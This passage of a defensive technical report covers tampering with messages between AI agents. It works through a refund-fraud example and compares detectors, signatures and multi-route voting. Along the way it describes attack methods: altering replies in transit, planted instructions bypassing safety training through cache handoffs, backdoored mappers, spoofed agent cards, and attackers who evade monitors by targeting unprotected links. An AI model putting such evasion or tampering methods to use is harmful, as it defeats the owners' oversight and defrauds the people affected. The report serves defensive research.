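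The same design could test whether agents notice a message that does not fit its sender's style or role. Researchers would keep the false date and either rewrite the reply in an unfamiliar style or add a request to skip the approval. They would need to avoid mentioning tampering, since the chess study suggests that a warning changes how agents behave.

A test should record noticing a mismatch separately from acting on it. *The Troy Moment* logs whether an agent only saw a message, cited it, verified it or acted on it, and a refund test could do the same. The refund test would need about 200 runs of each version to detect a rise in objections from 10% to 20% with reasonable confidence.

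The supervisor shouldn't always reject a message that contradicts an earlier one, because the database agent might have misread the record the first time and now be correcting itself. If the honest correction and the altered reply use the same words, the supervisor can't tell them apart from the text. The experiment should therefore count how often the supervisor checks the original record before it pays. How much extra work these checks add depends on how often honest agents correct themselves, which researchers could measure by running the system without an attacker.

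## Can a separate checker tell that a message was altered?

Receiving agents have their own work to do, and in the chess experiment by Le Mercier and colleagues, warning them about deceit left the team in worse positions when there was no deceit. An owner can instead put a separate checker between the agents to examine each message before delivery and block or flag suspicious ones.

A checker can use information that the supervisor in the refund example doesn't have, such as measurements from inside a language model or a large sample of an agent's earlier messages. But it has no copy of the original message either, so it has to compare the received message with something else.

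### Checking claims against other evidence

Li and colleagues tested a checker that compares a message with the evidence the receiving agent has from other sources. It uses natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether one text supports or contradicts another. If the message conflicts with the other evidence, the checker replaces it with a neutral placeholder, and the agents continue without the original message.

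In the refund fraud, this could expose the false delivery date only if the supervisor also has the true date from another source.

Checks take time and block some genuine messages, so the researchers tried monitoring only the links they had ranked as most dangerous. They tested this on customer service cases, with two models and five communication structures. They also reran each attack with blocking switched off, to avoid counting attacks that would have failed anyway as prevented.

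| Links monitored | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without an attack | Untampered messages flagged | Checks made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked 20% | 32.2% | 93.3% | 14.1% | 3,105 |
| Random 20% | 14.0% | 97.4% | 14.8% | 2,925 |
| Top-ranked 40% | 33.1% | 92.0% | 14.2% | 6,008 |
| Random 40% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 14.8% | 5,944 |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% | 14.0% | 13,990 |

Monitoring the top-ranked fifth of links prevented nearly as many attacks as monitoring all of them, with less than a quarter of the checks. The estimates are rough because they come from only ten combinations of model and structure. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 21% to 44% for the top-ranked fifth and from 0% to 29% for a random fifth.

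The ranked placement also lowered accuracy by about four percentage points more than the random one. The checker flagged about the same share of untampered messages under both placements, but losing one presumably does more harm on a link the agents depend on.

Even with every link monitored, two thirds of the attacks got through. One likely reason is that tampering does the most damage on links where only one agent holds a fact, and there the checker has the least to compare the message against. False alarms may also have cancelled out some of the benefit, since a missing true message can also lead to a wrong decision.

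### Attackers who know which links are monitored

A fixed list of monitored links is a weakness if the attacker learns it. Li and colleagues tested chain, ring and hub networks in which a defender could protect two links and an attacker could tamper with three. An attacker who knew how the links were ranked, but not which ones were protected, targeted the top three, two of which were protected, and succeeded 9.2% of the time. An attacker who also knew which links were protected targeted the best unprotected ones and succeeded 58.3% of the time.

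The defender did better by picking two links at random from the top four before each run. This lowered the informed attacker's success rate to 47.8% but raised the less informed attacker's to 12.8%. Picking from the top three barely changed the informed attacker's success rate, because that attacker could still guess too often which links were covered.

The 9.2% figure seems too low for a checker that misses two thirds of attacks. The researchers probably assumed here that tampering with a protected link always fails. If so, a real checker would do worse against both attackers.

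Ranked protection also helped less against outside attackers. When the attacker could use only links that someone outside the system can influence, protecting the highest-ranked of those links lowered the attack success rate in a hub from 16.3% to 10.4%. It made little or no difference in a chain, ring or mesh, where these attacks rarely worked even without protection.

### A language model as judge

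A language model can also read the agents' output and decide whether to let it through. Lun and colleagues tried this against their 2026 reconstruction of the agent-in-the-middle attack. The table gives averages over four communication structures.

| Framework and task | Attack success without a judge | Attack success with a judge | Untampered outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, multiple choice | 60.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
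| AutoGen, HumanEval | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, MBPP | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Camel, multiple choice | 30.2% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Camel, HumanEval | 37.0% | 0% | 40.9% |
| Camel, MBPP | 27.5% | 0% | 44.2% |

The judge stopped almost every attack, but that doesn't show it can recognize tampering, since a judge that blocked everything would also stop every attack. On Camel's MBPP programming problems, the judge blocked 44.2% of outputs when nobody had tampered with anything, while an attacker who tampered with every task spoiled 27.5% of them. The system's owner would therefore lose more work to the judge than to a constant attack. However, a blocked program is a visible failure, while an altered one may go into use.

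The same judge blocked no untampered outputs on AutoGen, so a false positive rate from one framework can't be assumed to hold in another.

In MetaGPT, using the judge also took 35 times as many tokens as running the agents alone, and the attack still succeeded on some tasks.

The orders inserted in these tests were conspicuous, such as to shift the letter of an answer or add a function to a program. A judge can recognise such an order as out of place without knowing anything about the task. But if a message said that a parcel arrived 12 days ago when it really arrived 41 days ago, the judge couldn't detect the error from the text alone.

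A language model judge did less well in *To trust or not to trust*, which had the model rate each message on six qualities and flagged messages with poor ratings. This caught 53% to 68% of intercepted messages, depending on the task and structure, and flagged 4% to 10% of messages in untampered runs. The attacker here wanted the agents to refuse their task, so the results don't contradict those of Lun and colleagues, but they suggest that near-perfect detection isn't typical.

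### Attention patterns

The main proposal in *To trust or not to trust* is to look at how a model processes a message instead of asking for its opinion. Language models contain attention heads, components that weight how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. The method measures how strongly each head draws on the message. If a head gives the n tokens of a message the weights α₁ to αₙ, its attention to the message is their geometric mean:

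a = (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/n)

The weights come from the last token of the input, just before the model would start its reply. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. They averaged the values across layers, leaving 32 numbers for each message.

To test how these numbers relate to faults in a message, the researchers assembled more than 20,000 examples. Some were sound, and each of the others had one of six faults: a factual error, a logical contradiction, irrelevance, bias, lack of clarity or poor language. Faulty messages generally drew more attention than sound ones, and some heads responded mainly to one kind of fault. The researchers then trained a simple statistical classifier for each fault. The checker blocks a message if any classifier's score is above its threshold.

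On the Camel framework, across three structures and four sets of tasks, the checker caught 79.5% to 87.1% of intercepted messages. It also flagged 6.7% to 9.6% of messages in untampered runs that reached the right answer. The attack made systems without the checker refuse most of their tasks, while systems with it refused 14% to 25%.

The attention values can come from a different model than the receiving agent's. When the agents ran on GPT-4o, whose internals outsiders can't see, Llama 3.1 8B read the same messages separately and caught about 80% of the intercepted ones. The check took 0.41 seconds per message on average, compared with 11.7 seconds for asking a model to rate the message.

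The checker is weakest at detecting factual errors, the fault that matters in the refund fraud. On the example messages, the classifier for factual errors caught 91% of the errors but also flagged 33% of the messages without one. The researchers therefore send uncertain cases to another model that can search the web, which helps with general knowledge but not with the delivery date of one customer's headphones. The interception tests used only attacks meant to cause a refusal, so they don't show whether the checker would catch a plausible false statement about an order.

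The researchers also tracked how often the checker flagged each agent's messages, and removed any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 tasks. This rule identified the source of the problem every time, removed no agents in untampered runs and cut the interception attack's success rate to 2.5% or less.

If an interceptor is altering the messages, though, this rule removes the honest agent whose messages look bad and leaves the attacker in control of the link. An attacker who alters only one message in 20 would also never come close to the 80% limit.

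### Recognising the sender

If the attacker's model writes the text of an altered message, it might not read like the purported sender's. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, trained a classifier to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent. They intended it for other uses, such as linking scam messages to one source or detecting that a company had quietly changed the model behind its service.

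The classifier reads both conversations together and gives the pair a score. The researchers trained it on agents with 15 different sets of instructions and tested it on agents with five new ones.

The results are reported as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random pair of conversations from the same agent than to a random pair from different agents. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

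The AUC was 0.77 when the classifier had one conversation from each agent, 0.83 with five from each and 0.94 with 50. An AUC of 0.77 still allows many errors. At one setting, the classifier wrongly matched 9.5% of pairs from different agents and correctly matched only 36.7% of pairs from the same agent, so a checker with that setting would let through about one impostor in ten and raise a false alarm on 63% of genuine conversations. With 50 conversations per agent, it would let through 7% of impostors and raise false alarms on 24% of genuine conversations.

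The classifier performed worse when it had only one message from each agent. In a separate test on agents running GPT-4.1 nano, its AUC was about 0.85 to 0.87 with three messages from each agent and 0.61 to 0.69 with one. The database agent's reply about the return window is a single message, probably shorter than most in the study. The shop could collect thousands of the agent's earlier replies for comparison, but White and colleagues did not test comparing a single message with a large sample.

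If an attacker altered every message on a link, the checker would eventually have enough text for a reliable comparison, but only after dozens of false messages had arrived.

The method works to some extent even when the attacker and the sender use the same model, because the agents in the main test shared a model and differed only in their instructions. Recognition is much easier when the models differ. A second classifier, trained on many labelled examples from each of six models, identified which one had written a conversation with 98% accuracy. An attacker who uses the sender's model with similar instructions would be harder to detect, as would one who changes only the date, because nearly all of the words would still be the sender's.

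The classifier also keeps working when another model rephrases everything an agent writes. Rephrasing lowered the AUC by about 0.10 for one pair, but using ten pairs brought it back to 0.94. This helps an investigator trace scammers, but it could be a drawback for a checker looking for tampering, because a message that an attacker's model has rewritten may still look like the original sender's.

### When altered and genuine messages look alike

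In the refund fraud, the database agent's true reply gives a delivery date 41 days ago, and the altered reply gives a date 12 days ago. The agent could truthfully have written the altered reply, word for word, about another order, so a checker that reads only the message can't tell that it was altered. If altered messages have the same mix of wording and content as genuine ones, any such checker flags both at the same rate. To catch 90% of altered messages, it would also have to block 90% of genuine ones.

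A common type of checker compares messages by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts have similar numbers. Some of these defences cut off agents whose messages have embeddings unlike the other agents'. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, shows in theory and in experiments with three stronger attacks that these defences fail when the attacker's messages have embeddings close to genuine ones.

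Another signal, how confident a model is in each word it generates, worked better. Using it to remove or discount doubtful messages made the systems more robust across several models and structures. The signal became less useful as the agents exchanged more rounds of messages, so a checker would have to act early. The attackers in this study were agents inside the system, but an interceptor's text doesn't come from the sender's model, so a checker would have to get confidence values for that text some other way.

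In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, an attack that kept altered messages close to the originals was considerably stealthier than the attacks used for comparison.

A checker can get around this limit with more information, but not by rereading the same messages. A copy of the shipping record, for example, would expose the false date however well the attacker imitated the database agent.

### Why most alarms would be false

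Even an accurate checker raises mostly false alarms when tampering is rare, as it probably is outside tests. Suppose an attacker alters one message in 1,000, and a checker catches 90% of altered messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 100,000 messages:

- 100 are altered, and the checker flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are untampered, and the checker flags 4,995 of them.

Of the 5,085 alarms, 4,995 are false, or about 98%. In general, if p is the share of messages that are altered, d the share of those that the checker catches and f its false positive rate, then:

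share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The attention checker did somewhat worse than assumed here, detecting 84% of altered messages with a false positive rate of 8%. At those rates, about 99% of alarms would be false. A checker that detects 90% of altered messages would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, or one untampered message in 1,100, for half of its alarms to be real. The language-model judge had a false positive rate of 0% on AutoGen, but not on Camel.

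How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does with flagged messages. If it blocks them all, it loses 5% of its legitimate traffic to stop a rare attack. If it looks up the original record instead, each false alarm adds only one lookup. The shop would then make about 5,000 lookups instead of 100,000 and still catch 90 of the 100 altered messages.

Several alarms on the same link are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose one link in 1,000 has an attacker who alters every message, and the checker flags 90% of altered messages and 5% of unaltered ones. It would flag three messages in a row with probability 0.9³, or 73%, on an attacked link and 0.05³, or about 0.01%, on an honest one. About 85% of these triple alarms would come from attacked links. This assumes that false alarms occur independently, which is doubtful, since an honest agent with an unusual way of writing could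 trigger them repeatedly. Waiting for several alarms also doesn't stop a thief who needs only one fraudulent refund.

### Agents that exchange internal states

Checkers of this kind work only on text, and some experimental systems no longer send any. As a language model reads, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in each layer. The keys affect how much the model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one, and the values contain the information it takes from that token. The software stores these numbers in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to process the same text twice.

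In a handoff of internal states, one agent sends this cache to another, which continues as if it had read the text itself. This saves time and avoids the loss of information that occurs when an agent puts its work into words. But the supervisor's log would contain a large block of numbers instead of the database agent's reply, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether the return window was open.

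*Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker alters the cache between two agents. Four agents solved problems in sequence, mostly running on a small Qwen model. The attacker could change the cache on its way to the next agent but not the instructions, the models or the final answer. The researchers first recorded how the agents' internal states changed when an ordinary text attack led them to a wrong answer. They then added that change to the cache in normal runs, without any hostile text.

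On school mathematics problems, this lowered accuracy from 87% to 43% when the attacker altered both keys and values on the first link. Random changes of the same size in the same place left accuracy at about 88%. A version of the attack trained to cause wrong answers lowered accuracy on one link to 2.7%.

The agents' mistakes looked like ordinary reasoning errors. In a problem about staying under a calorie limit, agents whose messages were not altered allowed a partial serving and answered 48 grams. After the tampering, they assumed only full servings counted, which the problem did not state, and answered 0 grams.

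Software can check a cache for signs of tampering, even though people can't read it. Wang and colleagues measured the typical size of the numbers in each layer during normal runs and flagged caches that differed too much from it. This simple test wrongly flagged about 4% of normal caches. Among changes to both keys and values, it caught 59% to 85% of the weakest, depending on how the researchers had derived the change, and all of those four times as strong. The weakest changes did little damage in the tests that varied the strength, so an attacker had to give up effectiveness to be harder to detect.

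The test was much worse at detecting changes made to an agent's internal state while the agent was working. It flagged weak changes of that kind no more often than it flagged untampered runs. The attackers also did not try to evade the test, though a real attacker who knew about it might.

### When one model reads and another answers

A cache normally works only with the model that produced it. To share caches between models, engineers train a mapper, a program that converts one model's keys and values into those of another. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model's safety training survives this transfer.

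In one experiment, a main agent asked a cheaper agent to read outside material, such as a web page, in which an attacker had planted an instruction. The main agent ran on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to ignore instructions in untrusted material. The cheaper agent, which ran on an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, sent back its cache, and the main agent answered without reading the text.

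| How the main agent received the material | Planted instructions it followed |
|---|---|
| Read the text itself | 0.4% |
| Through four mappers with the default training data | 26.2% to 29.7% |
| Through the worst of the eight mappers | 44.2% |
| From the cache of an undefended 8B model, with no mapper | 31.9% |

The result without a mapper shows that conversion errors can't be the main cause. Meta-SecAlign's protection seems to come mostly from how the model reads untrusted text, so it disappears when another model reads that text instead. For comparison, the undefended Llama 3.1 8B followed 34.7% of the planted instructions when it read them itself.

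Handoffs also weakened models' refusals of harmful requests. In 13 of the 24 tested combinations of model family, mapper and training data, the receiving model complied with significantly more harmful requests even though nobody had attacked the handoff. When the attacker replaced the reading model with one stripped of its safety training, compliance rose in all 24, by 16 to 45 percentage points. The receiving model kept most of its general ability, so routine performance tests would probably not reveal the problem.

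These attackers planted text, sent harmful requests or controlled the model that did the reading. None of them intercepted a cache on its way between agents. However, a mapper's operator would be in much the same position as a broker's, since every handoff passes through the mapper. Baser and colleagues also found that someone can build a back door into a mapper by tampering with its training data.

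One defence is a small program trained to correct the converted cache before the receiving model uses it. Against the model without safety training, it brought compliance with harmful requests to within 4.5 percentage points of the receiving model's normal level, with almost no loss of ability. It also lowered the success rate of planted instructions from 29.6% to 10.0%, largely by making the agent refuse. The agent refused 24% of requests that contained a planted instruction and none of the clean ones. A stricter version stopped every planted instruction but also refused 18% of clean requests.

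An attacker who knew the correction program's parameters retrained the reading model to get around it, and then succeeded on 73% to 88% of harmful requests. Baser and colleagues conclude that the program is not a substitute for authenticating a cache's source.

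## Can a message be protected without judging its content?

The standard protection against tampering is a digital signature. The sender's software computes a short value from the message and a secret key, and the receiver's software checks that value. An altered message fails the check before any model reads it. Because the check doesn't depend on what the message means, it catches a plausible change to a delivery date as easily as a strange order.

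*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposal for protecting the missions that operators send to robots, gives the usual definition. A signature scheme has three algorithms:

- KeyGen produces a private key, which the sender keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have.
- Sign takes the private key and a message m and produces a signature σ.
- Verify takes the public key, m and σ, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

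The scheme is secure if an attacker can't, in practice, produce a valid signature on a new message, even after obtaining signatures on other messages they chose.

### Signing the refund reply

In the refund example, signing would work like this:

1. The database agent's model writes that the return window has closed. The agent's program puts the reply into a fixed format, along with the order number and an identifier for the supervisor's question.
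2. The program signs the whole text with the database agent's private key and sends text and signature to the broker.
3. The attacker, at the broker, changes 41 days to 12 and reverses the verdict.
4. The supervisor's program runs Verify with the database agent's public key, which the shop installed in advance. The signature belongs to the original text, so the result is 0.
5. The program discards the message and raises an alarm. The supervisor's model never sees the false date.

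The order number and the identifier prevent a simpler attack, in which the attacker saves a genuine signed reply about an order that did qualify and delivers it in place of this one. If the signature covered only the sentence about the return window, the old reply would still pass verification.

Even one extra space in the signed text invalidates the signature, so an intermediary that harmlessly reformatted a message would trigger a false alarm. *AuthGuard-R* prevents this by signing a canonical encoding, in which the same content always produces the same bytes.

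A signature can't restore the original message, and the attacker can still delay or delete it. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested signatures in handoffs where one agent passes a task's requirements to another and software checks the resulting action against them. When an attacker altered the requirements on the way, the system with signatures refused to act in 97.9% of runs and never broke a genuine requirement. Without signatures, the software enforced the forged requirement. In the shop, the software would check every refund against the attacker's 60-day limit.

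A language model used as the final check cost as much as the signed system and, under attack, allowed violations in a larger share of runs, by about 20 percentage points. But when the signed system refuses to act, the work doesn't get done, so an attacker who tampers with everything can still halt it.

### Why a digest alone does not help

Sending a digest with a message isn't enough to protect it, because computing a digest requires no secret. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into a 32-byte value, and changing 41 to 12 in the text produces a completely different value. But an attacker who changes the message can compute the new digest and send both, and the supervisor's program will find that they match.

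A digest is useful if the sender combines it with a secret key, as most signature schemes do, or if it reaches the receiver by a route the attacker doesn't control. MIRROR, Lun and colleagues' system, relies on separate routes.

### Keys for every agent

To use signatures, each agent needs its own pair of keys, and each receiver needs a reliable list of the others' public keys. The number of key pairs grows with the number of agents, not links, so a mesh of six agents would need six key pairs to cover its 30 one-way links. Owners also have to replace keys regularly and after any leak, and receivers have to learn the new key and stop accepting the old one. This is routine work within one company but harder among companies that run their agents independently.

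The model never needs to see a private key, because the program around it does the signing. This weakens the objection of Lun and colleagues, who consider private keys a poor fit for agent systems because their components tend to leak what is in their context. An agent that can run commands on the same machine might still find the key, and the malicious versions of LiteLLM searched machines for such secrets. A separate signing service would keep the key out of reach, but a hijacked agent could still ask the service to sign false messages.

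### What the A2A protocol requires

Agents from different companies can communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google introduced in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs. More than 150 organisations support it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. Under version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an agent publishes its name, skills and network address in a document called an Agent Card.

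| Protection | Status in A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connections in production | Required |
| Server checks the client's credentials on every request | Required |
| Client checks the server's TLS certificate | Recommended |
| Signature on an Agent Card | Optional |
| Client verifies a signature before trusting a card | Recommended |
| Client rejects expired or revoked keys when verifying a card | Required |
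| Signature on a message or a result | No field for one |

The first three protect single connections, so they don't stop an intermediary that decrypts the traffic. Card signatures protect an agent's description, not what it later writes. The specification's message fields include a role, but it shows only whether the client or the server sent the message. The protocol allows extensions, so two companies could agree to sign their messages, but each receiver would need software to check the signatures.

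Card signing still matters for interception because a forged card can put an attacker between two agents. Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) describes a card that copies a trusted one and changes only the network address. A client that accepts the forged card will open a properly encrypted connection to the attacker, who can then relay everything to the real agent and alter the answers. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, notes that a signature travels with the card, so it still works after the card has been stored or passed through a registry. TLS protects the card only during the connection. In AG2, developers have to turn on both signing and verification themselves.

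Verification also depends on having the right public key. A card's signature may include a web address for the key, and the specification lets clients fetch the key from there. An attacker who forges the whole card can give the address of their own key, and the forged signature will then verify. A client can avoid this by using its own list of trusted keys, which the specification also allows. Even then, Ghumare points out, a valid signature doesn't show that the organisation behind the key deserves trust.

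Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, looked for weaknesses that would remain even if everyone followed the specification and switched on every optional safeguard. They used language models to turn the specification into a map of 37 states and the permitted moves between them. They searched this map for possible attacks, checked them by hand and confirmed eleven. One involves trust in signing keys. Another arises because identity doesn't carry over from one connection to the next. If agent A asks B for something and B asks C, then C can identify B as the caller but can't verify that the request began with A. The researchers propose a signed token that would travel along the whole chain.

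### What A2ASecBench found

In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) attacked a system built from the protocol's official samples, which they adapted to travel, healthcare and finance. Their six attacks show what an attacker can do as an agent or a user in the system, but none of them rewrites a message between agents.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Success rate | With a commercial filter |
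|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | Publishes near-copies of a trusted agent's card | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Runs an agent with functions its card doesn't mention | 100% | Not tested |
| Half-open task flooding | Starts many tasks and leaves them waiting for input | 100% | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | Makes agents pass work around in a loop | 100% | 66–73% |
| Request forgery | Gets an agent to fetch private internal data | 100% | 23–48% |
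| Script injection | Hides code in a result that the user's browser displays | 100% | 91–94% |

Signatures could stop card spoofing. In the test, an agent had to pick the genuine card out of 11 by reading them. The models did only slightly better than choosing at random, which would fail 91% of the time. A program with the real agent's public key could identify the genuine card by checking its signature.

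Signing would do little to stop the other attacks because their messages are authentic. A cloaked agent has a valid card but does more than the card lists. Adding one such agent lowered the system's score on ordinary healthcare tasks from 0.87 to 0.60. In request forgery and script injection, an honest agent forwards the harmful content unchanged, so a signature would correctly confirm that nobody had altered it.

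Li, Chu and colleagues want a stricter version of A2A that cryptographically binds each agent to its identity and capabilities. Keys can do this for identity. For capabilities, Lotfi and colleagues suggest that a third party sign a statement of what an agent can do, but this wouldn't show how the agent behaves once it is running. The benchmark used demonstration software, so its near-perfect success rates may not apply to production systems with their own limits on tasks and access.

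### Signatures from model providers

An agent's signature protects a message from when the sending program signs it until the receiving program verifies it. On the refund reply's seven-stop path, signing happens at stop 3 and verification at stop 5, so the signature protects the reply from the broker at stop 4. A router that connects the agents to their models handles the reply at stop 2, before signing, and again at stop 6, after verification. If the router changes the date at stop 2, the database agent's program will sign the false date.

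Protecting stop 2 requires a signature from the company that runs the model. When Liu and colleagues published their router study in April 2026, no provider enforced any cryptographic check between the model and the customer. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes one based on DKIM, the system mail servers use to sign outgoing email. A gateway on the provider's side would sign the model's output, and software on the customer's machine would verify it.

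The provider's signature would probably have to cover the request as well as the response. Otherwise a router could return a genuine signed response to a different question. This would also help at stop 6, because the supervisor's program could detect that the model had answered an altered request and ignore the answer. But a strict comparison would also reject the format conversions that honest routers make, so providers and routers would have to agree on which parts of the request may change.

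Xie, Wu and colleagues suggest securing routers without the providers' help by running them in a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or modify. The hardware would give customers proof of which code the router was running, and the operator could still schedule requests and bill for them. This would cover both stops 2 and 6, but customers would have to trust the hardware and the router's code. The grey-market resellers most likely to tamper also have the least reason to adopt it.

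### MIRROR: several routes and a vote

MIRROR is meant for systems whose owners don't want to manage keys. It sends each message over several routes, such as separate gateways, brokers or network paths, and accepts the version that arrives over a strict majority of them.

The model writes its reply only once. The sending program puts the reply into a canonical encoding m and computes its digest H(m). It then uses k = 2t + 1 routes, sending both m and H(m) over t + 1 of them and only H(m) over the other t.

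The receiving program then counts the digests. If the same digest arrives by more than k/2 routes, the program takes the message from any full copy that matches it. Otherwise, it rejects the message. A route that fails to deliver in time isn't counted, but the threshold stays at k/2, so an attacker can't get an altered message accepted by blocking other routes.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the attacker controls c of the k routes and can read, change, delay or drop anything on them. The theorem makes four assumptions:

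1. All honest routes deliver identical bytes and digests.
2. Given a message, the attacker can't find a different one with the same digest. Cryptographers call this second-preimage resistance.
3. The sending and receiving agents are honest.
4. The attacker controls fewer than half the routes: c < k/2.

Under these assumptions, the receiver accepts an altered message only with negligible probability, and it recovers the original without another call to the model.

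The proof is mostly counting. The attacker controls at most t of the k = 2t + 1 routes, so at least t + 1 are honest. All the honest routes report H(m), so H(m) has a majority.

To get a false message m′ accepted, the attacker would have to make its digest win the vote or supply m′ as the text behind the winning digest. Winning the vote takes t + 1 votes, and the attacker has at most t. Supplying m′ behind the winning digest would require H(m′) to equal H(m), which the second assumption rules out. At least one genuine copy of the full message arrives, because t + 1 routes carry it and the attacker controls at most t of them.

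An attacker who controls t + 1 or more routes succeeds. The attacker can report the digest of m′ on all of them, which gives that digest a majority. Only t routes carry digests alone, so at least one of the attacker's routes carries the full text, and the attacker can deliver m′ on it.

For delivery, a failed route counts the same as a hostile one. If c of the k routes are hostile and f honest routes fail, the message still gets through as long as c + f < k/2. With five routes, MIRROR can handle one hostile route and one outage. With one hostile route and two outages, no digest gets the three votes it needs and the message is lost, but the attacker still can't replace it.

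### Five routes for one refund reply

Suppose the shop sends the database agent's reply over five routes, split 2, 2 and 1 among three providers, and the attacker controls provider A.

| Route | Provider | Carries | What arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Full message and digest | Altered: 12 days |
| 2 | A | Full message and digest | Altered: 12 days |
| 3 | B | Full message and digest | Original: 41 days |
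| 4 | B | Digest | Digest of the original |
| 5 | C | Digest | Digest of the original |

The original wins by three votes to two, and the supervisor's program takes the text from route 3. The result would be the same if the attacker controlled B or C. But any two providers together have at least three routes, so an attacker who controlled both would win. Using five separate providers would protect against an attacker who controlled any two of them.

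If one provider runs all five routes, the attacker can change every copy, and the false date wins the vote unanimously. Adding more routes through the same provider wouldn't help. Lun and colleagues therefore advise against letting any single provider, region or administrative domain carry a majority of the routes.

An owner may not be able to tell whether two providers are independent, because resellers with different names can depend on the same aggregator, as in Crosley's example of a route with four hops. MIRROR also reduces privacy. In the example, providers A and B can both read the customer's details, whereas a single broker would have shown them to one company.

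### Test results

When MIRROR used five routes in an AutoGen chain, the attack success rate on MBPP programming problems was 0% if the attacker controlled one or two routes and 100% if it controlled three or more. The rate was also 0% for AutoGen and Camel in every combination of task and communication structure when the attacker controlled fewer than half of the routes. The same was true in MetaGPT. There, MIRROR also avoided the language-model judge's high token use because it makes no extra calls to a model.

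These results follow from the design, as the researchers say. An attacker who controls a minority of routes can't change what the receiving model reads, so the system behaves as though nobody had attacked it. Once the attacker controls a majority, their text gets through every time, as it would with no defence. The attack's success rate then reaches 100% only because the undefended attack already succeeded on all of AutoGen's programming problems. On Camel's chain, where it succeeded on 54.1% of MBPP problems, the rate would presumably have jumped to about 54%. The test is mainly useful for checking that the software has no serious bugs.

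The researchers didn't test whether MIRROR's routes are independent. All the routes were parallel requests to one shared backend, and the researchers assigned some of them to the attacker. By their own rule, this arrangement would give no protection against someone who controlled the backend. The shared backend also ensured that honest copies always matched, so the results don't show how often small differences between real services would cause MIRROR to reject genuine messages. The researchers didn't measure the added delay either.

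The researchers' software also replaces routes that disagree with the majority. An attacker could exploit this by slowing an honest route until the software drops it, and might then gain a majority without taking over another route. The researchers claim no benefit from this feature and didn't test it against an attacker who adapts to it.

The MIRROR paper does not compare MIRROR with signatures in an experiment. It accepts that signatures give a stronger guarantee, because they expose tampering on a single route without needing a majority, and it recommends them wherever a system for managing keys already exists. The two methods could also be combined. If the shop signed its messages and sent full copies over several routes, one honest route would be enough, since the supervisor's program could identify the genuine copy by its signature.

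### False messages that pass every check

Signatures and MIRROR both show that a message arrived as it was sent. If an attacker has taken over the database agent, the agent will sign the false delivery date and send identical copies over every route, so both checks will pass. *PCM* (2026) makes the same point about signatures, also using a refund as its example.

In that example, one agent asks another to refund $120 and adds that a named person approved refunds of up to $200 for the order. The second agent has only the first agent's word for the approval. *PCM* proposes that messages carry proof of such claims, drawn from records that the agent can't write. The difficulty is defining exactly when a record supports a claim, so that different companies' software reaches the same answer.

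An honest agent can also sign something false, for instance after reading a planted instruction. If only some links carry signed messages, an attacker can alter a message on an unsigned link, and an agent that believes it may repeat the falsehood to others under its own valid signature.

Signatures do little about ordinary mistakes. In *Signed but Not Safe*, the improvement in runs without tampering came from checking actions against the requirements, not from signatures. Structured handoffs led to unsafe actions in 56.2% of runs without this check and 14.6% with it.

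Even a perfect record of who sent what can't correct data that was wrong at the source. If the courier entered the wrong delivery date, the database agent would report the date as entered, the signature would verify, all five routes would deliver the same date, and the shop would still make the wrong refund decision.
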